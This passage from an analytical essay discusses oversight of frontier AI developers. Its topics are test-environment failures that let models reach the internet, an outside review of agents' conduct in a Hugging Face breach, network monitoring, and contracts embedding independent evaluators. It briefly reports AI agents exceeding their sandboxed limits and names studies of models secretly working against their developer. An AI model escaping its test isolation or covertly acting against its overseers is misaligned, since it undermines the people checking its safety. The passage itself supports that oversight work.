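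The two developers also describe their own responsibility differently. Anthropic lists precautions that either side could have taken, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests, and says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". OpenAI attributes the Irregular incident to the test environment and doesn't say its own staff should have checked it.

Anthropic's approach is the right one for a company that buys such work. An intelligent customer has to supervise what it buys. Anthropic surely employed people who could tell whether a computer was online, and an engineer could have checked in a few minutes by trying to open a public web page from the test machine. But apparently neither company had clearly given anyone the job of checking.

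An automatic alarm on any connection to the outside would have been far more effective than reading more test records afterwards. Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed were part of the incidents. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six, and raising that chance to 90% would have required a sample of about 45,000.

A contract for this kind of test should name the person who checks the isolation before the first run and after every change, the person who watches the network, and everyone who can stop the test. It should also set a deadline for reporting incidents, perhaps 24 hours. OpenAI's planned review covers most of these points, as well as who may approve internet access or weaker safeguards.

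Closer monitoring may conflict with the Code's rule that developers must not analyse an independent evaluator's test runs without permission. This conflict is probably avoidable if the developer monitors only where the traffic goes and the evaluator monitors what the model does.

Developers also share suppliers. By their own accounts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each relied on Irregular to keep their models offline and were affected by its faulty set-ups. Irregular is preparing a paper on safe testing, which could help other suppliers avoid the same error. Anthropic had resumed outside hacking tests with new controls by the end of August, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026).

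### The review after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's test set-up was at issue in the Hugging Face breach, so the company invited outsiders to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two staff from METR and one researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, found at OpenAI's offices.

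OpenAI limited the review to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. The reviewers could therefore explain what the models had done, but could not judge whether OpenAI had supervised them properly or whether the breach could happen again.

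The visit was meant to last two days but grew to six, split into three trips. On the second trip the reviewers clarified how OpenAI had put the data together, and on the third they received a more complete set of records because they had pointed out gaps. They also learned on the third trip that a recurring term they had taken for a project stage was the name of one of the AI agents. They might have published that mistake if they had stopped after two days.

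Six days was still very little time for three people to review about 1,300 extremely long records. Even if all three worked every day, each would have had to read roughly 72 records a day. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report. In return, the public report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers can put some trust in this statement because the reviewers who made it had seen the removed material.

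METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement when drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Their disclosure, which is to their credit, shows that the wish for future invitations can put pressure on an evaluator's independence, as payment can.

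That dependence would weaken if developers could not easily refuse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is also investigating Anthropic's three incidents.

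### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. An embedded evaluator can spend months following how a company makes decisions, whereas an ordinary evaluator sees a single model shortly before release.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

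The terms that Anthropic announced for METR on 15 October are much better than those Reuters described. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cannot veto a report and can remove only narrow kinds of information agreed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly. The six METR staff may not share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means the evaluators can't ask those colleagues for help. Reuters says the companies also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would be worse, because there are too few good evaluators.

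Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have these rights, although some press reports gave that impression. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels, with only METR at the top. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

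Accenture is the most doubtful choice. Anthropic pays it directly for its work, and the two companies already had a joint business group, whose first product, according to Anthropic, centres on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore makes money when Claude sells. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against embedding firms that have other significant business with the developer. Accenture's AI specialists may be competent, but an unfavourable report would be bad for their employer.

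OpenAI signed the agreements with its four outside evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to.

| Evaluator | People and time | Subject | Publication |
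|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, since October 2026 | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No approval needed; narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

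Zvi's comparison with employees is fair, but the agreements are a large improvement on earlier practice. Apollo's team will have about 500 working days between them, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face review. METR can set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI selected, though OpenAI acknowledges this is narrower than METR's proposal.

Apollo has also accepted an unusual rule that it can't publish what employees say in conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents one person's mistaken remark from becoming a finding, but it also gives OpenAI a way to keep an accurate remark out of the report. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The October dismissals may have left employees too nervous to talk, in which case the rule will matter less.

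None of the four initial projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI and Transluce hope to begin a second assessment in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks, and Transluce would learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.
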